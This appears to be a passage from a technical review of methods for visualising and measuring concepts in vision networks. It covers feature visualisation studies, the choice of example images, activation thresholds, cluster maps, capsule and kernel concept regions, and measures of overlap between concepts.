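Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in all these experiments. In the last one, people did fairly well without any references, perhaps because they could often guess that the main object mattered. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Showing both kinds together, or blurring everything in a photograph except the most important patch, gave about the same accuracy.

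These experiments studied a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 130,000 responses. Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs and less often with synthetic images. Synthetic images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but still less than photographs. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

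The main comparisons used the photographs that activated a unit most and least, which makes the task as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations in the 2023 study, accuracy fell sharply. So people who could recognise a unit's strongest cases often could not judge the intermediate ones, where a concept's boundary is likely to be.

### Misleading visualisations

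Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualisations while barely changing how it classifies photographs. In one modified network, the visualisations showed an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the visualisations of the entire last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photographs from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, all 512 units of a layer had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change at all. This works because optimised images differ from photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. An auditor who receives a network from somebody else therefore can't rely on visualisations alone.

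Deliberate manipulation is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two of different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

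A difference in the earliest layers might be harmless, because a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in fine texture. But a good visualisation should resemble photographs in the middle layers, which respond to things like parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that investigators should use visualisations to suggest hypotheses, and combine them with real images and other methods to test those hypotheses. The check covered one visualisation method and the class outputs of one network, so newer methods need their own check.

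### Newer methods and vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these techniques on convolutional networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that there was still no generally accepted way to make feature visualisations for vision transformers. Methods have since appeared, including a single framework for convolutional networks and transformers that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. It covers intermediate layers as well as outputs. They also use activation maximisation to generate adversarial examples, so the close relationship between the two still matters in newer networks.

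Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, replaces the objective of maximising a response with one of matching the activations of real reference images. For each channel, it sorts the activations across positions in the new image, does the same for the references, and reduces the difference between the sorted lists. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 0 and 1 at three positions of the new image, and the averaged sorted list for the references is 0, 2, 4. The targets are then 4, 0 and 2, so the strongest position stays the strongest. An image that repeats the same stripe everywhere would have too many high activations and match poorly, unless the references also repeat it. For inner units, VITAL also weights activations by how much they contribute to the unit, which helps remove irrelevant backgrounds.

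Görgün and colleagues tested how recognisable the images were by using a separate network, CLIP, to classify them. The table gives the percentage that CLIP classified correctly. "Frequency-based" refers to the method of Olah and colleagues, and MACO is a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each frequency at its typical value in photographs.

| Network | Frequency-based | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
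|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

Even the network being explained often put the older methods' images in the wrong class. ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of its MACO images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of its VITAL images.

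People also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. In a study with 42 participants, accuracy for inner units of ResNet-50 was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the frequency-based method. The study compared only synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's are more useful than photographs.

VITAL's main advantage for studying a concept's extent is that it aims at typical members instead of peak activation. On a flattened map of five dog breeds, its images fell near the middle of each breed's photographs, while the frequency-based images collapsed to a single point far from all of them. Görgün and colleagues also divided the photographs in each of three classes into ten clusters and made an image from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. These images spread across the varieties within each class. An investigator could do the same for parts of a stripes cluster,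 or for successive positions on a centroid line.

However, the investigator must choose the references, and VITAL can show only what they contain. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references for ResNet-50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. VITAL should do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check almost automatically, because it optimises the image to have realistic activations in several layers. Its results for transformers are for class outputs, and some classes still fail, such as "scorpion" and "water snake" in ViT-L-32, whose images did not clearly show the animal.

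Researchers still use real images, not only synthetic ones, to study the inner features of transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the real image patches that activate each feature most strongly. Features in early layers often respond to only a few patches in a photograph, sometimes just one, so it is hard to tell from the whole photograph what activated them.

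## Which real images should be shown for a concept?

A cluster can have thousands of members, but a person can look closely at only a few dozen. The rule for choosing those images therefore affects what the viewer concludes about what the concept covers.

| Images shown | What they are good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest responders | Finding clear members | The viewer names something too narrow, or something else that these images share |
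| Members nearest the centroid | Seeing a typical member | The concept looks more uniform than it is |
| Random members | Seeing what most members look like | Rare kinds don't appear |
| Members from each tenth of the activation range | Seeing what changes as the response weakens | Rare members look as common as ordinary ones |
| Members near another cluster | Looking for the boundary | The viewer takes an arbitrary dividing line for a real edge |

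### Strong, typical and random members

Most researchers show the images that score highest for the concept. If the network computes a vector for each patch, they first have to combine the patch scores into one score per image. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), they usually take the average. Suppose the concept is stripes, and four of a photograph's 196 patches show a striped tie and score 10, while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.2, so the photograph ranks below one that scores 1 everywhere. Ranking by the highest patch score would reverse the order. Researchers who rank by the average will therefore rarely see small striped objects.

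It also helps to show which part of each image matters. For convolutional networks, *PURE* (2024) describes tracing a unit's response back to the pixels, smoothing the result and cropping the image to the area that contributed most.

The images that activate a unit most can be a poor guide even to the concept it detects best. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi searched one layer of AlexNet, an early network, for the unit whose active area best matched the outlines of trains. The first photograph of a train ranked only 27th among the images that activated this unit most, so someone who looked at the top nine would not have seen one.

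Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking a name against only the images that activate a unit most strongly doesn't show whether the name fits images with weaker responses, or whether other images that fit the name activate the unit at all.

Choosing the members nearest the centroid avoids extreme cases but leaves out much of the variation. In the six-member example, choosing the two strongest responders gives F and E, and choosing the two members nearest the centroid gives B and E. Neither rule selects C or D, the two members farthest apart.

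Random members represent the cluster more fairly, but a small sample can miss rare kinds of image. An investigator needs 299 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the cluster.

One comparison seems to favour top images over random ones. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a language model described units from five images, and a second step predicted activations from the descriptions. For units that respond to images, descriptions based on top images scored 0.160 and those based on random images scored 0.140. But the test images were also among each unit's top 20, so the comparison shows little about weaker responses. The random images came from the whole collection of 23,000, so most of them probably had little to do with the unit.

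### Sampling across the activation range

To see weaker responses, the investigator can divide the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and pick random images from each. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, did this for sparse autoencoder features to avoid being misled by top examples.

Choosing images at equal steps of activation reveals rare members of a concept that quantiles can miss, as it does for positions on a centroid line. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares the two methods for visualisations along lines in representation space. Most activations were near zero, so quantiles put too many points there. Equal steps gave more informative pictures, judged by eye.

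The investigator should print the number of images beside each interval, to show how common each level of response is.

Oikarinen and colleagues show how to study rare concepts without losing track of these proportions. They choose images with a probability that depends on both the unit's activation and an automatic estimate of whether the concept is present. They then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the images, so one that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

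### How far down the range is the signal reliable?

Images from the lower part of the range are useful only if the investigator can tell which of them show the concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, using transformers that process images or text. Their main image collections were COCO, Pascal and OpenSurfaces, in which people had outlined objects, parts or materials. They represented each concept by a vector, using methods that included k-means centroids and trained classifiers. They scored each patch by taking the dot product of its activation vector with the concept vector.

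The scores of patches inside a concept's outline overlapped heavily with those of patches from images without the concept. In OpenSurfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches inside the outlines scored higher than 98% of the patches from the other images. But most images that contained a concept had at least one patch above that level.

An invented example shows what this means for a gallery of patches. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patches show stripes. About 200 of these will score above the 98% level, along with 190 of the 9,500 other patches. Roughly half the patches above the level will then show stripes, compared with 3% of those below it.

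Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether they could use the highest patch score to detect a concept anywhere in an image. The table gives F1 scores for k-means centroids in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
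|---|---|---|---|
| Average patch score | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.674 |
| Score of a vector for the whole image | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.563 |
| Asking the model if the concept is present | 0.686 | 0.491 | 0.680 |
| Highest patch score | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.798 |

The highest patch score also worked best with classifier directions, reaching 0.827 on COCO. The centroid results depend partly on human labels, because the researchers matched each concept to whichever cluster detected it best on a separate set of images.

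To find out how much of the range was reliable, researchers varied the score that a patch had to exceed. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of patches inside the outlines exceeded it. A lower threshold caught more real cases but also many more false ones. The best fraction was somewhat larger in later layers, often 10% to 30% for images, but almost never above 50%. A fixed fraction of 10% beat the best alternative method on seven of eight image and text datasets. The choice of fraction made little difference for sparse autoencoders, probably because their training already sets most activations to zero.

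Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by *attention*, the step in which a transformer updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of information from all the patches. In their simplified model, a patch's score changes from *sᵢ* to

*sᵢ* + *λ* Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ sⱼ*,

where *λ* is a positive constant. The weights *αᵢⱼ* add up to 1 for each patch *i* and are proportional to *e* to the power *γsᵢsⱼ*, where *γ* is another positive constant. High-scoring patches therefore draw mostly on other high-scoring patches.

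Suppose eight patches score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5. After one step, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the top two scores has grown by 39%, and the gap between the second-highest score and the rest has grown by 27%. After very many steps, the differences between the highest scores would be small relative to the scores themselves, but real networks have too few layers for this to happen.

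An experiment supports the explanation. Removing the parts of the attention step most aligned with a concept reduced the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle fifth, and did so more than random removals did in 80 of 83 cases. The theory doesn't explain why a few patches score higher to begin with.

Patches at the top of the range are the most likely to belong to the concept, but they don't show everything it covers. The 10% threshold excludes 90% of the patches that people had marked as showing a concept.

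Some patches with lower positive scores show the concept, but many don't, so a person should label a random sample from each interval. The gallery can then include the percentage in each interval that show the concept. It should also show the whole photograph around each patch, because a low-scoring patch often comes from an image with a high-scoring patch elsewhere.

### Images that fall outside the concept

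A viewer who sees only members of a concept can't tell which of their shared properties matter. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much low-activating images help. For each of 1,000 sparse autoencoder features in each collection, they chose five pairs of new photographs with similar overall representations but very different activations of the feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then had to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation.

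For features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, the language model was right 66.3% of the time on bird photographs when given only top-activating images as references. Adding low-activating images raised this to 73.0%. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 73.2% on car photographs, but only from 74.7% to 76.9% on the broader ImageNet collection. Low-activating images seem to help most when the images in a collection are alike, although people might benefit by a different amount.

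Low-activating images still can't separate properties that always occur together. For one feature, the reference images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a bird's pose or a bird in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature in the representation and decoded the result into a picture, the tail became whiter. Adding such edited pictures to the top- and low-activating images raised accuracy on birds to 74.8%.

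A low-activating image can also differ from a concept in too many ways to reveal its boundary. A photograph of a lake shows that the concept "stripes" doesn't cover everything, but checked cloth is more informative. One way to find such close cases is the *silhouette coefficient*,

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is an image's average distance from the other members of its cluster and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an image with a value near 0 lies close to the boundary. In the earlier k-means example, the fence's value is 0.74, so it isn't a borderline case. The investigator should show images from both sides of the boundary.

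### Splitting a unit's top images

Sometimes a unit's strongest responders have nothing obvious in common. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony and colleagues sorted such images by clustering them in the full representation space. They used a late layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network, and a collection with 130 images from each ImageNet class. Their method has four steps:

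1. Take the 100 images that activate a unit most, and record each image's activations across all 2,048 units in the layer.
2. Merge the closest images into groups, then the closest groups, until the remaining groups are farther apart than a chosen distance. This gives the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number, and remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1, to get a concept vector.

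Unit 35 responded to both apples and sports fields, and the method separated the two. The images with the largest projections onto each new vector showed only apples or only sports scenes. Unit 16 responded to many kinds of elliptical object, but its images stayed in one cluster. Different objects can therefore belong to a single concept if they share a shape.

Unit 1 was less clear-cut. Its images formed one cluster of general underwater scenes and another of scuba divers, but these merged when the researchers chose a larger distance in the second step. So the number of concepts in a unit can depend on how finely the investigator divides them.

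The procedure gives clean groups partly because it discards images that don't fit. Three of unit 35's top images showed a net-like pattern, and the method dropped them because there were fewer than five. Only 52 of the 100 images remained. In a small test, eight participants always spotted the image that came from a different concept, but this doesn't show whether the discarded images formed concepts of their own. An investigator studying how much a concept covers should display the discarded images separately.

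Choosing images by one unit's activation also misses concepts that depend on moderate activations in many units. A zebra image might activate units for stripes, legs and animals without being a top image for any of them. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) therefore clusters images by their activations across the whole layer. It first divides each unit's activations by their largest absolute value, so that units with large activations don't dominate the distances between images.

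### Two-dimensional maps

A gallery shows individual images but not how groups of images are arranged. *Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) shows this arrangement on a map. It takes each image's vector from the last hidden layer, reduces it to two coordinates with UMAP and plots it as a point. Because the points would overlap in large collections, it outlines the dense regions for each human-defined category and adds a few representative images.

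One of their maps shows Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. The classes spread over only four groups. Some bags and trousers lie near dresses, and the examples shown all have a long, stretched shape. This shared shape may explain the grouping, but a handful of images can't establish that.

Grossmann and colleagues also explain why simpler maps can hide a concept's extent. Plotting only a sample of the images can miss outliers and fine patterns, and plotting one average point per class hides all the variation within the class.

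*Concept Clusters* (Wolf, 2023), a student project, changes the order of the steps by running k-means in the full space and then drawing each cluster as a picture on a network diagram. The picture is the image nearest the cluster's centre. Larger pictures represent larger clusters, and clusters with nearby centres appear closer together. Selecting a cluster shows up to ten random images for each label it contains, so the viewer doesn't have to rely on the central image.

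When Wolf clustered only the bags in Fashion-MNIST, they separated into those with prominent handles and those with small handles or none. K-means would have divided them anyway, so this isn't strong evidence of two distinct kinds. But bags with and without handles also fell into different clusters when Wolf clustered the whole dataset, which makes it more likely that handles matter in the representation. Similarly, short-sleeved shirts tended to join T-shirts, and long-sleeved shirts often joined sweaters and jackets, although all the shirts had the same label.

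### False and missing neighbours

A two-dimensional map of a space with hundreds of dimensions can't preserve every distance. Wolf describes two resulting errors. *False neighbours* are close on the map but far apart in the original space, and *missing neighbours* are close in the original space but far apart on the map.

If we plot only the first two numbers of each vector in the six-member example, we get false neighbours. C is at (3, 4, 3) and D is at (3, 4, −3), so both appear at (3, 4), although they are 6 units apart.

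UMAP can place images far apart even when a network represents them alike, so a single concept may look like two. Many flat world maps similarly put Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges, although they are less than 100 kilometres apart, because the mapmaker had to cut the globe somewhere.

Clustering before flattening, as Wolf and Bäuerle and colleagues do, keeps these errors out of the clusters. The errors can still affect the drawing, because the distances between more than three cluster centres usually don't fit exactly on a page. The investigator can check any interesting part of a map by choosing an image there, finding its ten nearest neighbours in the full space and marking them on the map. If the marked images are scattered across the map, the chosen image has missing neighbours. If unmarked images surround it, some may be false neighbours, which the investigator can identify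 from their distances to it in the full space.

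## How can the region a concept occupies be measured?

With a trajectory or a gallery, the viewer has to judge where a concept ends. An investigator can instead fit a region, a rule that puts every activation vector either inside or outside the concept, and then count how many new examples of the concept and how many unrelated images fall inside it. Density-based clustering can give degrees of membership rather than a strict inside or outside.

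### Fitting a capsule

*Capsule Lens* describes a region that limits the direction and the length of an activation vector. The fitting takes three steps:

1. Scale every member's activation vector to length 1, average the scaled vectors, and scale the average to length 1. The result is the *axis*, *u*.
2. Calculate each member's cosine distance from the axis, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The largest of these distances is the *span*.
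3. Record the shortest and longest lengths among the original vectors.

The capsule contains every vector whose cosine distance from the axis is at most the span and whose length is between the two bounds. It is a cone around the axis, cut off by a sphere at each end.

In the six-member example, the axis is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Only C and D lie off it, each at a cosine distance of 0.14, or an angle of 31 degrees. The lengths run from 3 to 7. Because a capsule extends equally far on all sides of its axis, this one also contains the vector (4, 3, 0), which has length 5 and is only 16 degrees from the axis, even though no member differs from the axis in that direction.

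### The span curve

The span depends on a single extreme member, so *Capsule Lens* adds a *span curve*. For each cosine distance, the curve gives the fraction of members within that distance of the axis. A similar curve describes their lengths.

The span curve contains the same information as the members' positions on a centroid line, after scaling has removed their lengths. Let *x̂* be a member scaled to length 1 and *c* the average of the scaled members, so *u* = *c*/|*c*|. The member's position on the line from the origin through *c* is

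*t* = *u* · (*x̂* − *c*) = *u* · *x̂* − |*c*|.

A member's cosine distance from the axis is 1 − *u* · *x̂* = 1 − |*c*| − *t*, where |*c*| is constant and *t* is the member's position along the line. The span curve therefore counts members along the line, starting from the end farthest from the origin.

For the concept "stripes" in layer 12 of a CLIP model, the span was 0.655, so the farthest member was about 70 degrees from the axis. The span curve rose sharply, flattened and rose sharply again because some members were close to the axis, others were much farther away, and few or none were in between. The span alone would not have revealed this gap. The curve for length rose smoothly, so the two groups were not apparent from length.

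*Capsule Lens* interprets the two rises as two clusters, but there could be more than two. In the six-member example, the span curve starts at 4/6, because four members lie on the axis, and jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.14, where it reaches both C and D, which are on opposite sides of the axis. Two equal groups on opposite sides would produce only one rise. To find out what the second group of striped images contains, the investigator has to cluster those images separately and look at them.

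### Coverage

The researchers tested capsules on 1,000 concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn and named boxes around objects. For each concept, they took the 100 images in which its box filled the largest share of the picture. They fitted a capsule to 50 of these images and measured the fraction of the other 50 that fell inside, which they call the *coverage*. Coverage averaged 94.3% across all the models and layers they tested, including some with text concepts.

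This result is not strong evidence that capsules fit concepts well, because almost any set of images would give a similar one. A new image falls outside the capsule only if it is farther from the axis than all 50 fitting images, shorter than all of them or longer than all of them. If the new image is similar to the fitting images, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 on each measurement, so each of these three cases has a 1 in 51 chance. The chances add up to 3/51, so we should expect a coverage of about 94.1%.

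The same calculation predicts 88.5% coverage with 25 fitting images and 97.0% with 100. The measured figures for visual concepts were 87.8% and 97.1%. The calculation does not depend on what the images show, so a capsule fitted to 50 random photographs should cover about 94% of other random photographs from the same collection.

### Separation

Coverage says nothing about the images that a region should exclude. The researchers therefore also tested each capsule on an equal number of images without the concept. If *p* is the fraction of held-out members inside the capsule and *q* is the fraction of other images inside it, the *separation* is

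*p* / (*p* + *q*).

A separation of 1 means only members fall inside, and 0.5 means other images are as likely to fall inside as members. *Capsule Lens* calls this score "disentanglement".

The table gives averages for visual concepts in four parts of vision models. We can estimate the last column from the other two.

| Part of the model | Coverage | Separation | Other images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
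| CLIP ViT-B/32, image encoder | 94.1% | 0.551 | About 77% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 94.1% | 0.533 | About 82% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | 94.6% | 0.504 | About 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, projector | 94.3% | 0.503 | About 93% |

Even in the best case, most unrelated images fall inside the capsule. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show stripes. At the rates for CLIP ViT-B/32, the capsule would contain 94 of the striped photographs and about 7,600 of the others. Only about 1.2% of the photographs inside the capsule would show stripes, compared with 1% of all 10,000.

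These are averages over all the layers tested, and separation rose towards the last layers of several image encoders. Capsules also worked better for some text concepts, with an average separation of 0.786 for groups of related words in a language model. So using capsules does not always produce scores as low as those for images.

These results have several likely causes. The most extreme samples widen the region. When the researchers set the span to include only 95% of the fitting samples, it shrank to between 71% and 83% of its original size. Each activation vector also describes a whole photograph, and the labelled box covered a median of 30% of the picture, so much of the vector may represent other things. A capsule's angles are measured from the origin, so a large component that all the vectors share, as in CLIP, makes the cones of different concepts overlap. Subtracting the overall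 mean before fitting might help.

Tightening every limit to include 80% of the fitting images instead of all of them raised separation for visual concepts by only 0.061 and reduced coverage by about a third.

### Capsules, cones, balls, bands and boxes

The researchers also fitted four other shapes to the same samples. The table gives averages over visual and text concepts, so its separation scores are higher than those above. The expected coverage comes from the same counting argument as before.

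| Shape | What it limits | Expected coverage | Measured coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | Angle from the axis, and length | 94.1% | 94.3% | 0.583 |
| Cone | Angle from the axis | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.578 |
| Ball | Distance from the centroid | 98.0% | 97.0% or 97.7% | 0.568 |
| Band | Length | 96.1% | 96.2% | 0.514 |
| Box | Every coordinate separately | Near 0 | 1.2% | 0.653 |

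*Capsule Lens* gives two different figures for the ball's coverage. The box fails because a vector must be within range on all 768 coordinates to fall inside it. A new vector has a 2 in 51 chance of being out of range on any one coordinate, so on average it is out of range on about 30. The box's separation score means little because so few images of any kind fall inside.

Direction matters more than length, since the band separates concepts barely better than chance. Of the shapes with useful coverage, the capsule separates concepts best, even when all the shapes use the same tighter percentile. But that comparison favours the capsule, because it applies two limits and the cone applies only one, so the capsule excludes more images of every kind.

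Comparing shapes with similar coverage reverses the result. A cone with its limit at the 90th percentile covered 86.2% of members and had a separation from other images of 0.635. A capsule with its limits at the 95th percentile did worse on both measures, with a coverage of 85.5% and a separation of 0.620. The limits on length are useful for describing a concept, but they don't seem to be good for excluding other images.

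Capsules are perhaps most useful for comparing the same concept across layers or stages of training. When the researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch, the average span in the last layer they examined fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, so each concept's images became much more alike in direction. Such comparisons need the same number of images each time because the span grows with sample size. In the language-model part of LLaVA, the average span was 0.482 with 25 images and 0.665 with 100. The axis is more stable, as two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 images of the same concept typically differed by about 10 degrees.

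### Learning a curved boundary

Capsules use only examples of the concept, so unrelated images don't affect the boundary. *Concept activation regions*, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, use both positive and negative examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes these regions as an alternative to Kim's concept vectors that replaces the linear classifier with a kernel classifier, which can learn a curved boundary.

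A kernel is a formula for how close two vectors are. Crabbé and van der Schaar usually use *e* to the power −*γ*²*D*², where *D* is the distance between the vectors and *γ* sets how quickly closeness falls as *D* grows. The *concept density* at a point is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones.

In their square of four animals, tigers and zebras are at opposite corners. Suppose the sides have length 1 and *γ* is 1. The tiger's closeness is 1 to itself and 0.14 to the zebra, for an average of 0.57. Its closeness to both the lion and the cow is 0.37. The density at the tiger's corner is the difference between 0.57 and 0.37, which is 0.20. By symmetry, it is also 0.20 at the zebra's corner and −0.20 at the other two. So the region of positive density has a separate piece around each striped animal.

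Calculating the density means comparing a new point with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a *support vector classifier*. The classifier learns a weight for each example, and most examples far from the boundary get a weight of zero.

Tests of the method used handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On 100 new examples, curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones, especially in later layers. Across 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, accuracy in the next-to-last layer averaged 93%.

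They also measured what fraction of each species' photographs fell inside each region, and compared this with the fraction that had the attribute according to human labels. The correlation was 0.86. The standard score based on concept vectors had a correlation of 0.52 and wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings. This comparison is not entirely fair to concept vectors, because their score measures how much a concept affects the network's prediction, and an attribute can be present without affecting that prediction.

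A flexible boundary also makes it easier to achieve high accuracy when the network does not represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the network to tell species apart and chose attributes that clearly go with particular species. A curved boundary could then enclose the clusters of all the white-breasted species even if the network did not represent white breasts as such. One way to check is to fit regions to arbitrary sets of species. If these regions are nearly as accurate, the accuracy for white breasts is only weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

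High accuracy is even less informative when the investigator starts from a cluster. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) fitted concept activation regions both to human-defined concepts and to clusters of activation vectors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They found that the regions for clusters were more accurate, and point out that a cluster's members lie close together by construction, while those of a human concept may be scattered.

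The boundary also depends on the negative examples. If the negatives for stripes are all photographs of lakes and skies, the region could include checked cloth and the classifier would still label every example correctly. The classifier's score approaches a constant far from the examples, so it puts all remote points on the same side of the boundary. If that side is "striped", the region has no outer limit.

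### Testing a region without fitting a shape

Another way to study a region is to check whether it is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured this using pairs of images that a network puts in the same class. For each pair, they marked ten equally spaced points on the line between the two activation vectors, passed each point through the rest of the network and counted how many the network still put in that class.

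Some of these points may not resemble any real image, so a second test used only real images. It linked each image to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two images of the same class, and counted how many images along the way also belonged to that class.

Classes were approximately convex by both measures in networks for images, sound, text and other data, and further training on the classes usually made them more convex. But the class regions in the last layer are always convex by the first measure, because a standard network separates its classes there with flat boundaries. A concept that combines classes need not be convex. For example, in the square of animals, the line from the tiger to the zebra passes through the centre, which is equally close to the lion and the cow.

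### Pairs of images at the boundary

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) describes a method that focuses on the boundary between two concepts. The method pairs activation vectors, one from each concept, that lie close together across the boundary. The first vector in each pair is the nearest neighbour of at least one vector in the other concept, and the second is the first vector's own nearest neighbour in that concept. The method then subtracts one vector in each pair from the other, scales the differences to length 1 and fits a single vector that matches their directions as closely as possible.

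We can apply this to the five patches that k-means sorted earlier. The closest pairs of striped and unstriped patches are the fence and the lake, and the shirt and the lake, both 6.4 apart. Their differences are (4, −5) and (5, −4), so the boundary vector points along (1, −1). Kim's method could find the same direction, but here the zebra and the sky don't affect it.

Walker compared the two kinds of vector in a small network trained on handwritten digits. For almost all pairs of digits, moving along the boundary vector raised the score of the intended digit more than moving along the concept activation vector did. A smaller change along the boundary vector was also enough to make the network reclassify a zero as a two. These results come from one simple task, where the concepts were the classes the network had learned. In a vision transformer, the method found fewer pairs in later layers,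 so the vectors there depended on fewer examples.

A boundary vector gives a direction across the edge but not the edge's location. The pairs are more useful for studying a concept's extent because they are real images that the investigator can show side by side. For stripes and checks, the pairs might include a loosely woven plaid and a shirt with faint cross-lines. The investigator should also print the distance within each pair, since the method finds nearest pairs even when a wide gap separates the concepts.

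### Close centroids and overlapping members

Two concepts can have the same centroid even when their members are far apart, so the distance between centroids is an easy but sometimes misleading test of overlap. Suppose one concept has members at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and another has members at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both centroids are at (0, 0), but every member of one concept is at least 4.2 from every member of the other.

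Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared centroid distance with overlap in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name, and recorded the model's activations midway through generating each image. They then estimated the overlap of a concept with its neighbours in three steps:

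1. Compare the concept's centroid with those of ten related concepts, and keep the related concepts whose centroids are closest as its neighbours. The cut-off is the closest quarter of all the centroid distances in the set, which also includes three unrelated concepts.
2. Set a radius equal to the median distance between two of the concept's own activation vectors.
3. Count the fraction of the concept's vectors that have at least one vector from a neighbour within that radius.

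| Concept | Some of its neighbours | Number of neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Puppy, labrador, husky | 5 | 0.89 |
| Bear | Grizzly, panda, koala | 5 | 0.82 |
| Horse | Mare, pony, donkey | 7 | 0.81 |
| Cat | Kitten, lynx, tiger | 5 | 0.77 |
| Castle | Fortress, palace, citadel | 6 | 0.27 |

"Castle" had nearly as many close centroids as "horse" but only a third as much overlap. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse vectors, while no single neighbour covered more than 12% of the castle vectors. The radius for castles was slightly larger, which should have made overlap easier to find. Someone who looked only at centroids could have concluded that the model barely distinguishes castles from fortresses.

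The low figure for castles is somewhat uncertain, because Wang and colleagues also state that it stayed at 0.27 when a stricter cut-off left only one neighbour, which conflicts with their finding that no neighbour covered more than 12%. Still, the overlap matched what happened when they modified the model to stop it drawing a concept. With the most aggressive method, the modified model could still draw about 32% of the castle's neighbours correctly, compared with 2% of the dog's.

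Overlap also has a direction, which a distance between centroids can't show. Suppose a region for horses contains 100 images, and a region for mares contains 30 of those images and no others. All the images in the mare region are also in the horse region, but only 30% of those in the horse region are in the mare region. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a symmetric measure, the number of images in both regions divided by the number in at least one, which is 0.3 here. The investigator should report both directions, because complete overlap in one direction and partial overlap in the other suggests that one concept is part of the other.

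The measured overlap depends on the layer and the stage of image generation. For castles, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers, and from 0.77 early in generation to 0.20 near the end. The ranking of concepts by overlap changed much less. A comparison such as "castles overlap less with their neighbours than horses do" is therefore more reliable than the overlap value for either concept, though the ranking is also worth checking in several layers.

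## Are visual concepts shaped like lines, balls or curved surfaces?

No single shape fits all the evidence from vision networks. Researchers have proposed single directions, flat subspaces, balls, curved surfaces, and mixtures of a few extreme examples. Straight lines account for much of the evidence, but many concepts seem to vary in more than one direction, and some are clearly curved. A straight line through the centroid suits some concepts and misrepresents others, depending on where their members lie.

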